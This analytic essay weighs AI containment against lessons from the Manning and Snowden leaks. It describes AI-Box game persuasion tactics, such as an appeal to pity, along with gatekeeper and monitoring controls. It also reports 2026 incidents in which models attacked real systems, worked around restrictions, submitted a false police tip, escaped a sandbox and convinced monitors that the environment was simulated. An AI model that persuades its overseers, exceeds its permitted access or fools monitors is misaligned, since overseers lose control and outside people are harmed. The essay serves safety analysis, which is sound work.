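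Yudkowsky has sometimes told a shorter version. In a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page accompanying his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes one win and leaves out the losses. He also writes that the gatekeeper bet $20 while he himself bet nothing, but under the original rules the AI player paid a gatekeeper who held out.

Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. The rules allow the players to reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Two days after he explained the purpose of the experiment, when he had already won the first two games, someone on the same mailing list asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky (2002) refused because he did not want readers to say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thought that readers who did not know what had happened would find it harder to convince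 themselves that it could not happen to them. The only hint he has given since is that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

### Later games

Others soon tried it, including Justin Corwin, who played the AI in 26 games with no time limit. He approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. According to *AI Boxing*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where most of these reports appear, both men won many times but not always.

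The best-documented run of games is by a LessWrong member called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in early 2013 and then won one that September. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* counts a game Tuxedage played as gatekeeper as the other win. The original rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other websites during the game, so Tuxedage had banned both.

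SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost that September game, was later asked whether he stood by his decision. He said that after a fair bit of thought he did not, and suggested that the conversation had put him into a temporary phase of wanting to let the AI out. With a real system, changing his mind later might not help, because he might not be able to contain the AI again.

Tuxedage then accepted two challengers, who each agreed to pay $300 to play, or $750 in total if they lost. Tuxedage failed to get out either time. The first, Alexei, had called the earlier results "weak sauce" and put his chance of losing at 2 percent. He got the rules changed so that the gatekeeper decided what was true in the story. If the AI player argued that people were dying while it sat in the box, he could reply that nobody dies in this world. He held out for two and a half hours, but reported nearly losing a couple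 of times.

The second challenger, who was anonymous, lasted five hours. He had studied Tuxedage's published advice on playing the AI, guessed what was coming and used some deception himself. Tuxedage had predicted a 90 percent chance of winning the first game, before the rule change, and 85 percent for the second. After a later win, Tuxedage had won two of five games as the AI. Tuxedage thinks that gatekeepers should win by default and that the AI's victories are exceptions.

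Most of these players kept their methods secret. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) published nearly the whole conversation, with the gatekeeper's consent, after an outside reviewer had judged the win legitimate. The gatekeeper had put the AI's chance of winning at zero, and pinkgothic, who claimed no particular skill at arguing, had expected to lose.

The argument that worked was an appeal to pity. Playing the AI, pinkgothic said that confinement without senses was cruel and would eventually damage the AI's ability to think. The developers could fix the damage by restoring an earlier copy, but the AI feared that they might already have done so many times without its being able to remember. It begged the gatekeeper to say that this was the first time. The gatekeeper said afterward that he had made a mistake by discussing release at all, and that he then became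 preoccupied with it.

Two details weaken the result. The players had agreed at the start that competent engineers had built the AI, and the reviewer thought this might have made the gatekeeper more trusting. They had also agreed that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper forgot to check the clock and released it at two hours and 32 minutes.

datawitch lost to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours and with no money at stake. The two kept their conversation private, partly because Ra had said things in it that Ra would not have wanted online. datawitch had been certain of winning, since the rules let a gatekeeper simply refuse to listen, and typed the words of release anyway.

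### What the games are evidence of

The games do show what Yudkowsky set out to show, that people who feel immune to persuasion may not be. Several people were sure that no human could talk them into releasing the AI, and then someone did. pinkgothic's gatekeeper and datawitch are the clearest examples. The players were an unusual group, but a few cases are enough to establish this point.

The games are much worse evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. The players were mostly volunteers from a community that spends a lot of time thinking about superhuman AI and takes strange arguments seriously. Many were curious about what the AI player would say, which is a bad trait in a guard. Published accounts probably also overrepresent games in which the AI was released, since a gatekeeper who wins easily has little to write about. At least two readers replied to datawitch that they had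 won games as gatekeeper, and one of them raised this problem.

Money may have mattered too. Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes games but only one of the three with high stakes. The gatekeeper who released him in that third game later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, and he remained in favor of boxing. Five games are too few to prove that people resist better when they have money to lose, but the results are consistent with it.

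A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than a few thousand dollars, and would know that the AI was real. But there would also be more to gain from letting it out. Unlike the AI in the game, a real one might have the cure it promises, and people could die if it stayed in the box. Higher stakes could therefore make a gatekeeper either more or less likely to release it.

Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or to one that makes sense only in a game. For example, an AI player could say that letting the AI out in the game would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. Some people suspected Yudkowsky's gatekeepers of conceding for that reason. His two defeats are evidence against outright collusion, since he is unlikely to have arranged to lose, but they don't rule out that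 he used such an argument in the games he won.

Defenders of the experiment reply that the AI player was only human. datawitch pointed out that a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for much longer than two hours, perhaps as a full-time job, against something faster and more knowledgeable than any person. The AI in the game also cannot escape by technical means. If gatekeepers sometimes lose under such easy conditions, they argue, a superhuman system should do better than the human player.

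This reply has some force, and recent evidence strengthens it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) found current models more persuasive than skilled people. In a real box, the system would be a stronger persuader than in the game, but the gatekeeper would also have better reasons to resist and, as pinkgothic noted, time to step away and consult other people. We can't tell from the games which difference is larger.

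One of datawitch's readers suggested prisons as a better comparison, because prisoners deal with guards every day and rarely escape. That is a fair point about persuaders who are no cleverer than their guards, but this view is about an AI system that would be cleverer than the people guarding it.

### The warning against conversation

Babcock and colleagues concluded from the experiment that developers should not let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. At a higher level still, they wrote, developers should handle even its log files and performance figures "with great care".

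Two-way conversation is riskier than a one-way report because the system can learn from the gatekeeper's replies. It can find out what the person cares about, drop an argument that isn't working and try another. Tuxedage gave AI players similar advice, telling them to look for whatever would sway their particular opponent.

The evidence behind the rule is weaker than the wording suggests. Babcock and colleagues wrote that others had "replicated" Yudkowsky's result and cited Corwin and Tuxedage, but they did not mention that all three had also lost games. They also cited a psychological study in which researchers led people to form false memories of committing a crime. That study is better evidence that conversation can mislead people, but it did not involve guarding anything. The evidence may still be enough to justify a precaution, because developers who want to avoid even a single release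 have reason to worry about a method that works some of the time.

Knowing when to apply the rule would be harder, because Babcock and colleagues did not say where the two levels lie. Developers who test a system by talking to it may not discover that it has passed the first level until somebody has already had the dangerous conversation. A cautious developer could begin with fixed questions and short answers, but would learn more slowly.

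### Alice, who is not tricked

All of this concerns a gatekeeper who changes sides or at least changes their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* They complain that people often mistake it for the claim that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid guard. They think an AI probably could, but their argument does not depend on that.

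In one thought experiment, an AI may talk to only one person, Alice. Its developers hope to get new technology from it that no human could invent. To build any of it, Alice has to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand. She never decides to release the AI, and she may follow every rule she has. But things now happen in the world because the AI specified them, so it has in effect acquired arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Developers could prevent this by burying the computers in concrete and letting nobody near them, but then the AI would be useless.

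A later AI-box game shows how the two arguments differ. The gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucrat, consulting colleagues and declaring tests illegal. He never typed the words that would release the AI, so under the rules it stayed in the box and he won. But by the end the AI player had obtained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's cell phones. The gatekeeper had also released nanobots (microscopic robots) designed by the AI into the atmosphere, after his fictional engineers had checked them.

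The leaks support the argument about Alice less than they support the argument about persuasion, because Manning and Snowden knew what they were taking. Alice is more like the unknown person who plugged in the thumb drive infected with Agent.btz, presumably just to move some files.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the question is now moot. Companies already connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because they can make more money from a model that can do more. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will use strict boxes, but it doesn't bear on whether a strict box would work.

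Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for the outputs they have in mind, such as a machine that no human engineer could have designed. They compare checking such a machine to studying a device made by aliens with a powerful incentive to trick you. The argument is weaker for more modest work. If Alice asks for a mathematical proof and a separate program can verify each line, she gets something useful without having to trust the system that wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat safety and usefulness almost as an either/or choice, but a box could give up some of each. How much depends on how much of the output Alice can check.

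## The view that better controls on people would have stopped the leaks

Others see the leaks as evidence that controls were missing, and think we can learn little from them about how well a real gatekeeper would do. Manning's brigade did not check what people carried out of the building, and nothing in the public record suggests that Snowden needed anyone's approval to copy files.

The senators who questioned officials in March 2011 mostly held this view. Collins blamed an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls", according to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Joseph Lieberman, the chairman, feared that agencies would use the leaks as an excuse to stop sharing information, which he compared to taking an axe to a problem that needed a scalpel.

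The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, pointed out in *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* that more than 99.9 percent of classified documents do not leak. This is some evidence that most people with access can be trusted, but it is the wrong measure for an AI box, where even one release may be unacceptable.

### Three controls that were missing

The House Intelligence Committee made the most specific case for this view. It wrote that "relatively simple changes" would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. It named three: automatically detecting malicious use of download tools such as wget, physically disabling removable media on the workstations of people who didn't need it for work, and requiring two-person control of transfers to removable media.

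Detection software can look for the download program or for the pattern it leaves, such as requests for numbered pages in order, made faster than anyone could click. Either method should have caught Manning, whose copying on March 28 averaged more than one connection every two seconds over the whole day. Collins noted that her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost instantly, and that a 2007 law already required the intelligence agencies to install some auditing.

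Snowden would have been harder to catch this way, because administrators used the same tools for their jobs. An alarm on every use of wget would have flagged a lot of ordinary work, and people tend to ignore alarms like that. His searches of other employees' personal drives might have been a better signal, since his job did not require them.

In 2011 the Defense Department was about to test a program the NSA had developed for this purpose. It picks out questionable events from the activity records that computers already keep and reports them to the people running the network. Takai and Ferguson expected it to be fairly cheap, because the department could add it to security software it was already installing. Some intelligence agencies had more capable commercial tools, but these were expensive even on small networks of similar machines. The developer of an AI box might accept the expense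 because it would have only a few machines and people to watch.

Disabling removable media is cruder, but it does not require anyone to judge what a user is up to. Takai and Ferguson called it the most expedient remedy for the weakness behind the 2010 leaks. The department mainly used its Host Based Security System, a program on each workstation that can block writing to discs and drives and lets administrators check the setting centrally. Where technicians had not yet installed it, they deleted the disc-writing software, removed the drives or disabled external devices in the machine's settings.

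By March 2011 the department had disabled writing on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. The remaining machines, probably still thousands of them, needed to write for operational reasons, and the program reports every write they make as it happens. It also reports every blocked attempt, which could reveal a disloyal insider before any data has left.

According to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, Ferguson told the senators that the department had begun installing such measures on computers in the United States in 2008, but that the varied, "cobbled together" systems in Iraq made this harder there. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of an item from a Defense Department security checklist, still requires every SIPRNet machine to have writing disabled by default. It also requires a list of the people approved to transfer data.

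A block on writing to removable media would probably have stopped Manning, who carried everything out on discs. It might not have stopped a systems administrator, who can often change a machine's settings. That may be why the committee specified *physically* disabling the media in Snowden's case.

*Two-person control* requires two authorized people to carry out an action together. The department applied it to some of the SIPRNet machines that could still write to removable media, setting up kiosks where nobody could make a disc alone. Under such a rule, Manning's brigade could have kept giving discs to the Iraqi forces, though more slowly. A would-be leaker has to either find an accomplice, who might report the request, or get the second person to approve the transfer without looking.

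Snowden's use of borrowed logins suggests that the two-person rule could fail if the second person only has to supply a password, because a colleague could simply lend it. The second person needs to be at the kiosk and look at what is being copied to the disc. The department also began issuing smart cards to its 500,000 SIPRNet users. This helps a little, because people can keep using a password after lending it but can't use a card while someone else has it. A card would not have hindered Manning, who used her own login.

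Administrators can get around many other controls, so the committee directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to those with the highest level of access and to some at the level below.

The committee's claim about quantity is convincing. If a second person had spent one minute on each of the 1.5 million documents that Snowden is supposed to have removed, the job would have taken about 12 years of full-time work. The claim that the changes might have stopped him altogether is weaker. It assumes that he would not have found a way around the new controls, though he had already found one around the NSA's logging. He might have settled for a few hundred documents, or photographed his screen. The committee conceded that nobody can reduce the risk of another Snowden to zero. Whether agencies carried out the controls, and how well they worked, is a separate question.

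Controls also have to cover every copy of the data. The State Department prohibited downloading to removable media on its own classified network, and Kennedy described an automated tool there that looked for unusual activity and staff who followed up on its findings. Manning got the cables through SIPRNet, which the Defense Department ran under looser rules. An AI developer could make the same mistake by guarding the main output while leaving transcripts and log files on an ordinary office server.

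After the leaks, the State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to its cable database and considered a search page that would show only a cable's subject line and similar details. Anyone who wanted the full text would have to request it through their own agency. Readers could still find out which cables existed, but a program like wget would have collected little more than their subject lines.

### The people who check data before it leaves

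Having two people at a kiosk is only useful if they know what to check. The Defense Department and its contractors have staff who do this, called *data transfer agents*, and theirs is probably the closest existing job to that of an AI gatekeeper. In a 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General defined them as people whom an authorizing officer has approved to move data to or from a computer system on removable media. The Inspector General also found that the NSA had not known how many it had.

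The Defense Security Service, which oversaw contractors' classified systems, counted these agents as privileged users, like systems administrators. Its *Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* requires an organization to name them in writing and train them to review data, use approved file formats, log transfers and handle incidents. The service's successor, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), provides a template for the appointment, the *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), which three people sign. A manager requests the appointment and promises to order transfers "only when absolutely necessary", the agent accepts responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the classification guides, which specify what is secret.

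The Defense Security Service's *Trusted Download* gives the procedure for taking unclassified or less sensitive files off a classified system. Most such systems cannot tell a secret sentence from a harmless one, so their owners must treat everything on them as secret until a person has checked it. For an ordinary Windows computer, the reviewer's main steps are these:

1. Use a brand-new disc or drive, and put the files in an empty folder so that nothing else comes along with them.
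2. Convert each file to plain text, a web page or one of three simple image formats.
3. Read the whole file, including headers, comments, tracked changes and hidden text. Slides need checking before conversion, because the reviewer has to pull apart layered objects and move or recolor any that are invisible.
4. Copy the files, lock the disc against further writing and compare the copies with the originals.
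5. Label the disc and record what was on it, who moved it and when.

The reviewer may not transfer a compiled program, which a person can't read, but may transfer its source code after reading it. Someone then rebuilds the program on the other side. On Unix systems, the reviewer must assume that any unintelligible data is classified. Another rule covers *aggregation*, because two files that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when read together.

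The only method the service considered safe was to print the material, have an expert read it and scan the paper into the other computer. Even then, it accepted that no procedure removes all the risk. After the 2010 leaks it also told contractors on SIPRNet to log every document they took off the network. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* required each entry to include the document's subject and size, the person who wanted it, the person who copied it and the serial number of the computer. A quarter of a million cables would have stood out in such a log if somebody had read it.

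Much of this would suit an AI box. A gatekeeper could accept only plain text, reject anything they cannot read, and keep a record of earlier outputs to check what they reveal when combined. Printing and scanning an output would remove data hidden in the file, but not a message hidden in the choice of words.

Other parts would suit it badly. For large printed documents, the service allowed reviewers to read as little as 20 percent. If the only harmful passage is on one page, a random sample of that size will miss it four times out of five. That may be acceptable when the main worry is a mislabeled report, but an AI system trying to get something past the reviewer could put it in a long document. A transfer agent also has a classification guide, but nobody has written a comparable guide to every kind of harmful output.

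### Ten gatekeepers instead of half a million users

In one respect, an AI box should be easier to protect than SIPRNet. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) argues that only a very small number of people need to interact directly with a contained system. Its developers can therefore screen and train those people carefully.

A simple calculation shows how much the numbers could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of deciding to leak, independently of everyone else. For *n* people, the chance of at least one leaker in a year is

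1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

With 500,000 users, the chance of at least one leaker in a year is about 39 percent. With ten gatekeepers, it is about one in 100,000. Over ten years, the chance rises to more than 99 percent for the large network, but only to about one in 10,000 for the box.

The true rate is unknown, but it matters little to the comparison as long as it is low and the same for both groups. The two rates may differ, though. To be as risky as the 500,000 users together, each of the ten gatekeepers would need a yearly chance of about 5 percent, nearly 50,000 times higher. Ordinary differences in character or morale are unlikely to produce a gap that large, but a very persuasive AI system might. Babcock and colleagues warned that the few people chosen could face "extremely clever trickery".

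There are other reasons to think gatekeepers would leak at a higher rate than the average SIPRNet user. Babcock and colleagues expected a laboratory with a working prototype to attract spies, who could concentrate on ten people much more easily than on half a million. They also thought an employee might release the system for ideological reasons. Screening may miss such a person, as it missed Snowden, who had passed his background checks and a polygraph.

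Ten may also be too low. Snowden had access as an administrator, not as an intended reader of the files. An AI developer also has administrators, engineers and hardware technicians, and the calculation should include anyone who can reach the model weights, even if they never read the output. If there are 1,000 such people, the chance of a leak at the same illustrative rate is about one in 1,000 per year, still far lower than for SIPRNet.

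### Two approvers and one persuasive system

A box could also use two-person control, so that nothing leaves until two gatekeepers have approved it. This helps less if both gatekeepers make the same mistakes.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that each approver wrongly accepts 1 percent of harmful outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same harmful output in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, which is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ (0 means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that the two always fail together), the chance that both fail is

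*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that one of them fails. With *p* at 1 percent and ρ at 0.2, the answer is about 0.21 percent, roughly 21 times higher. Put differently, once the first approver has made a mistake, the second has about a 21 percent chance of making it too, instead of 1 percent. Over 100 harmful outputs, the chance that at least one gets through rises from about 1 percent to about 19 percent.

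A correlation of 0.2 seems plausible. Two approvers with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, and the second may relax after seeing the first one's signature. A persuasive system adds another cause, because both approvers read its words, and an argument that works on one well-informed, careful person is more likely than usual to work on another.

A human leaker is in a weaker position than a confined AI system. Someone in Snowden's place who needed a second signature would have had to approach a colleague, risking exposure each time. A confined system can try an argument on one gatekeeper and, if it fails, try another argument the next day. It loses very little by asking unless the developers treat such an attempt as a reason to shut it down.

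Developers can reduce the correlation. One approver could talk to the system while the other sees only the final output. The two could also have different expertise and report to different managers. It might also help to prevent the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and to add outside supervisors and test them with varied drills, both of which Babcock and colleagues suggested. In a drill, someone might slip a known harmful output into the queue to see who approves it. Drills could also show how often approvers fail together, although an output that a person wrote for practice may be easier to catch than one from a capable system.

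### How much a narrow channel protects

Developers can also use hardware to limit how much data leaves the box, regardless of what the gatekeepers or anyone else approves.

This limit protects large files very well. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) and the channel lets out one megabyte of text a day, which is more than a person could read carefully. Sending the weights through it would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. Even if someone could compress them to a hundredth of their size, it would take 27 years. The limit works against disloyal gatekeepers as well as careless ones, as long as they cannot get to the machine and pull out a drive. Manning and Snowden could take so much because nothing limited how much one person could copy.

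A narrower channel also leaves less room for persuasion. Babcock and colleagues' strictest category, "heavy containment", includes a yes-or-no version of Yampolskiy's multiple-choice limit, with the answers shuffled before anyone sees them, presumably so that the system cannot send a message through their order. Even without the shuffling, ten such answers allow only 1,024 outputs, too few to convey an appeal to pity or a bribe. But Babcock and colleagues doubted that developers would accept such limits, because whoever applied them would fall behind competitors. They expected responsible developers to accept only measures that did not raise their costs too much, and a channel wide enough for ordinary work also lets the system try to persuade people.

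Even the narrowest useful channel can let out a harmful answer. Suppose engineers ask whether a new chemical process is safe to run, and the system wrongly answers yes. That answer is a single bit, the smallest unit of information. Two loyal, well-trained approvers could pass it on without breaking any rule.

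## The view that leakers are the wrong comparison

The third view holds that the gatekeeper to worry about is an honest one, like "Alice" in Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment, who has little in common with Manning or Snowden. If so, the leaks are a poor guide to how an AI box would fail.

### How a gatekeeper's position differs from a leaker's

Manning and Snowden leaked for their own reasons, but a confined model would have to give its gatekeeper a reason to help it. This makes a disloyal gatekeeper less likely, especially if only a handful of people guard the model. The advantage is limited, though, because motives often form on the job. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), co-written by a former head of the British government's personnel security agency, notes that most known disloyal insiders turned against their organizations after joining. Screening new staff can't catch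 a motive that doesn't exist yet, and the model could give a gatekeeper one through the text they read.

A file is the same for every reader. Manning had to search for the reports that disturbed her, and she could compare them with others on the same subject. A gatekeeper mostly sees what the model produces, and the model can omit information or change its approach from one reader to the next. This weakens the case for the box whether the gatekeeper is disloyal or honest. Martin and Mercer add that people tend to trust a system too much if it is usually right, so a long record of accurate answers could help one very damaging falsehood go unnoticed.

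Leakers also need time. Manning and Snowden copied files for months, and anyone who looked at the right records during that time could have caught them. Approving an output takes a moment and is the gatekeeper's job, so software that detects unusual behavior would have nothing to flag. Some of the controls that might have stopped the leaks would therefore be weaker against a gatekeeper.

One approval is not always enough to cause harm, though. A false "yes, it is safe" might get no further check, but a design for a new machine still has to pass through engineers, suppliers and tests, and somebody along the way may notice the problem. A gatekeeper who wanted to steal the model weights would, much like Snowden, have to move a very large amount of data in secret.

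An honest gatekeeper's clearest advantage over a leaker is not needing secrecy. Manning and Snowden could not ask a colleague whether releasing the files was a good idea without giving themselves away, but an honest gatekeeper can ask for a second opinion, admit to being unsure and keep a full record. The threat of prison, which may deter someone planning a leak, is less useful here because it can't deter someone who thinks the output is harmless. It might make that person read more carefully, which helps only if careful reading would reveal the harm.

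### The AI system as the insider

Martin and Mercer keep the comparison with insiders but apply it to the AI system instead of its gatekeeper. They define an insider more narrowly than usual, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". An organization that gives an AI system access to its data and infrastructure trusts the system much as it would trust an employee.

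They use Snowden as their example of an insider who expands his own access, and suggest that an AI system could do the same by persuading a systems administrator that it needs wider permissions to finish its work. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden asked colleagues for their credentials. The gatekeeper would then correspond to the colleague who lent a login, and the model to Snowden. That seems a better match than treating the gatekeeper as the leaker, because the colleague meant no harm and the request looked like part of the job.

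Organizations also tend to give AI systems a lot of access from the start, because they use the systems to process more data than people can. Martin and Mercer expect a harmful system to be harder to detect than a harmful employee, because the system works faster, its behavior is unfamiliar, and its training data probably includes every published insider case.

They do not think that current language models intend to deceive, and they attribute apparent deceit to ambiguous instructions and statistical patterns in the training data. This may not matter much to someone guarding a network, since Agent.btz had no intentions either. Later tests have produced behavior that resembles a disloyal employee's. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and coaching a person to act for them.

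If the AI is the insider, its owners can borrow from personnel security, the practice of deciding whom to trust and checking that they stay trustworthy. Martin and Mercer think most of the measures used after someone gets access carry over to AI. Owners can limit what the AI reaches, inspect what leaves, monitor it automatically and investigate anything odd. An AI box is an extreme version of these measures, and the gatekeeper is one of them.

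Vetting and deterrence carry over less well to AI. Martin and Mercer say that none of the usual checks on a job applicant applies directly to an AI system, but they offer looser counterparts.

| Measure for people | Possible counterpart for AI | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Checking education and work history | Model cards, which describe a model's purpose and test results | The developer usually writes the card. |
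| Checking criminal records | A public body's register of wrongdoing by AI systems | Martin and Mercer knew of no such register in 2025. |
| Looking for debts or suspicious contacts | Examining the training data | Data can suggest a risk but does not reveal what the model will do. |
| Psychological assessment | Personality tests for models | Results are patchy, and the wording of the prompt affects them. |
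| Dismissal or prosecution | Taking the system out of service | The threat may have no effect on the system. |

An AI system is easier to vet than a person in one respect, because testers can put it through a huge number of situations, perhaps in a single day, while judging a person reliably takes much longer. This helps only if the tests include the situation in which the system goes wrong. Martin and Mercer also warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original system did, even though new training can change the system's behavior.

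### "They won't"

The comparison with leakers assumes that somebody will isolate the AI in the first place. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* opens with the answer "They won't." Yudkowsky and Soares recall that skeptics used to tell them nobody would be dumb enough to give a powerful AI much freedom, and that any sensible developer would make it work through well-trained and suspicious gatekeepers.

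In their view, the higher earnings of connected models settled the matter. They add that companies now build AI into too much software for people to monitor all its activity. Holding back, they argue, would gain a company little, because a more reckless competitor would end up in control.

*So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026), a talk at the security conference BSidesSF, addressed how Anthropic protects its model weights. Ziyad Edher works on infrastructure and security at the company. According to a published summary of the talk, a true air gap is impractical when researchers work remotely. Anthropic instead limits the volume of outgoing data, since the weights take up several terabytes while legitimate traffic runs at megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, sending out two terabytes would take about 23 days. Like any limit on volume, this guards against theft like Snowden's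 but not against short messages or commands.

Yudkowsky and Soares's commercial argument applies best to products. A company testing an unreleased model has no customers to disappoint, so it should lose less by disconnecting the model. The 2026 incidents are informative because many happened during tests, including some that were supposed to be isolated.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. It gives unreleased models simulated targets to measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that some of the models had attacked real targets.

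Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the company's account of one test, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into an employer's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the employer that accidentally matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave addresses inside the simulation, but internet access was "unintentionally made available", and in a handful of runs models targeted the real company instead.

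Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

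Irregular traced the disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic counted three and later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Both companies agree that the connection was open by mistake.

Irregular said nobody noticed the real attacks sooner partly because they looked like normal work, as Snowden's copying did. A test of hacking skills is full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything the model is supposed to do. The real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also had little time to look, because it typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. It added that existing tools mostly protect an organization from attack and do less to protect outsiders from a system the organization is running.

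Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September 2026 it withdrew part of that judgment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When investigators replayed parts of the most serious run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had not warned it of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Vetting people has the same weakness, since it finds only what the vetters thought to check for.

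Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Nobody had to approve the models' actions before they took effect, so the models had no gatekeeper to persuade. The people who left the connection open were more like the owner of the infected thumb drive in 2008 than like leakers, because they made a breach possible without knowing it. That somewhat supports the view that honest mistakes matter more than disloyalty, but the mistake was in building the isolated environment, not in judging what came out of it.

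Something like persuasion happened later, in a test of Anthropic's monitoring. Investigators gave records of the incidents to new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. The monitors missed the most serious case because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behavior reliably. Martin and Mercer recommend having AI systems check one another, as colleagues might, and this test shows that an AI checker can be fooled. It would be a stretch to draw conclusions about human gatekeepers from it.

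Developers may have little choice but to use automated checks. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan flagged. A person working full time would need more than 75 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and gotten around restrictions on data and on their own web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and these cases were much less severe than the earlier ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web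 access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not say how many incidents it had found or how often they occurred.

The best-documented case began on July 18, when Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

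The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though it was closer to three months by the time they heard.

Here too, nobody had to approve the action. The tip was three sentences long, so a limit on traffic volume would not have stopped it. A gatekeeper who read it before it went out would very likely have rejected it, because a computer program cannot have seen anyone near a crime scene. The case therefore supports having a gatekeeper, at least for errors this obvious.

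Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It said most of the cases involved what it calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

### People chose many of these connections

Someone who favors boxes can reply that these incidents are weak evidence about whether a box would work, since people had decided to do without one or had failed to close it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately turned on internet access in its own hacking tests. OpenAI, whose models took part, said the purpose was to let them find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. Rijo reports that Anthropic also left some tests connected on purpose, to grade Claude on real-world tasks.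 Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet, and testing without it may underestimate what a model can do. The Defense Department left disc drives working in Iraq for a similar reason, to avoid making the work harder.

Anthropic's next steps suggest that the choice is reversible, at least for tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. The tests now run without internet access by default, and testers are supposed to verify this before each evaluation. Anthropic allows exceptions but first wants to know whether it can detect and stop a model that goes outside its permitted targets. It has also set its computing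 clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

The reply does not cover every case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had chosen that connection or left it open by mistake, and the models did not need to persuade anyone. A developer who wants to isolate an AI therefore has to worry about the technical barriers as well as the human gatekeepers.

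The new rules also don't show that developers will confine models that people pay to use. Anthropic's October suspension applies to internal evaluations and is meant to be temporary. Customers who want an AI agent to answer email or fill in forms are paying for the connection, and for such products Yudkowsky and Soares's "They won't" has been right so far.

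## Whether controls on insiders have worked since 2010

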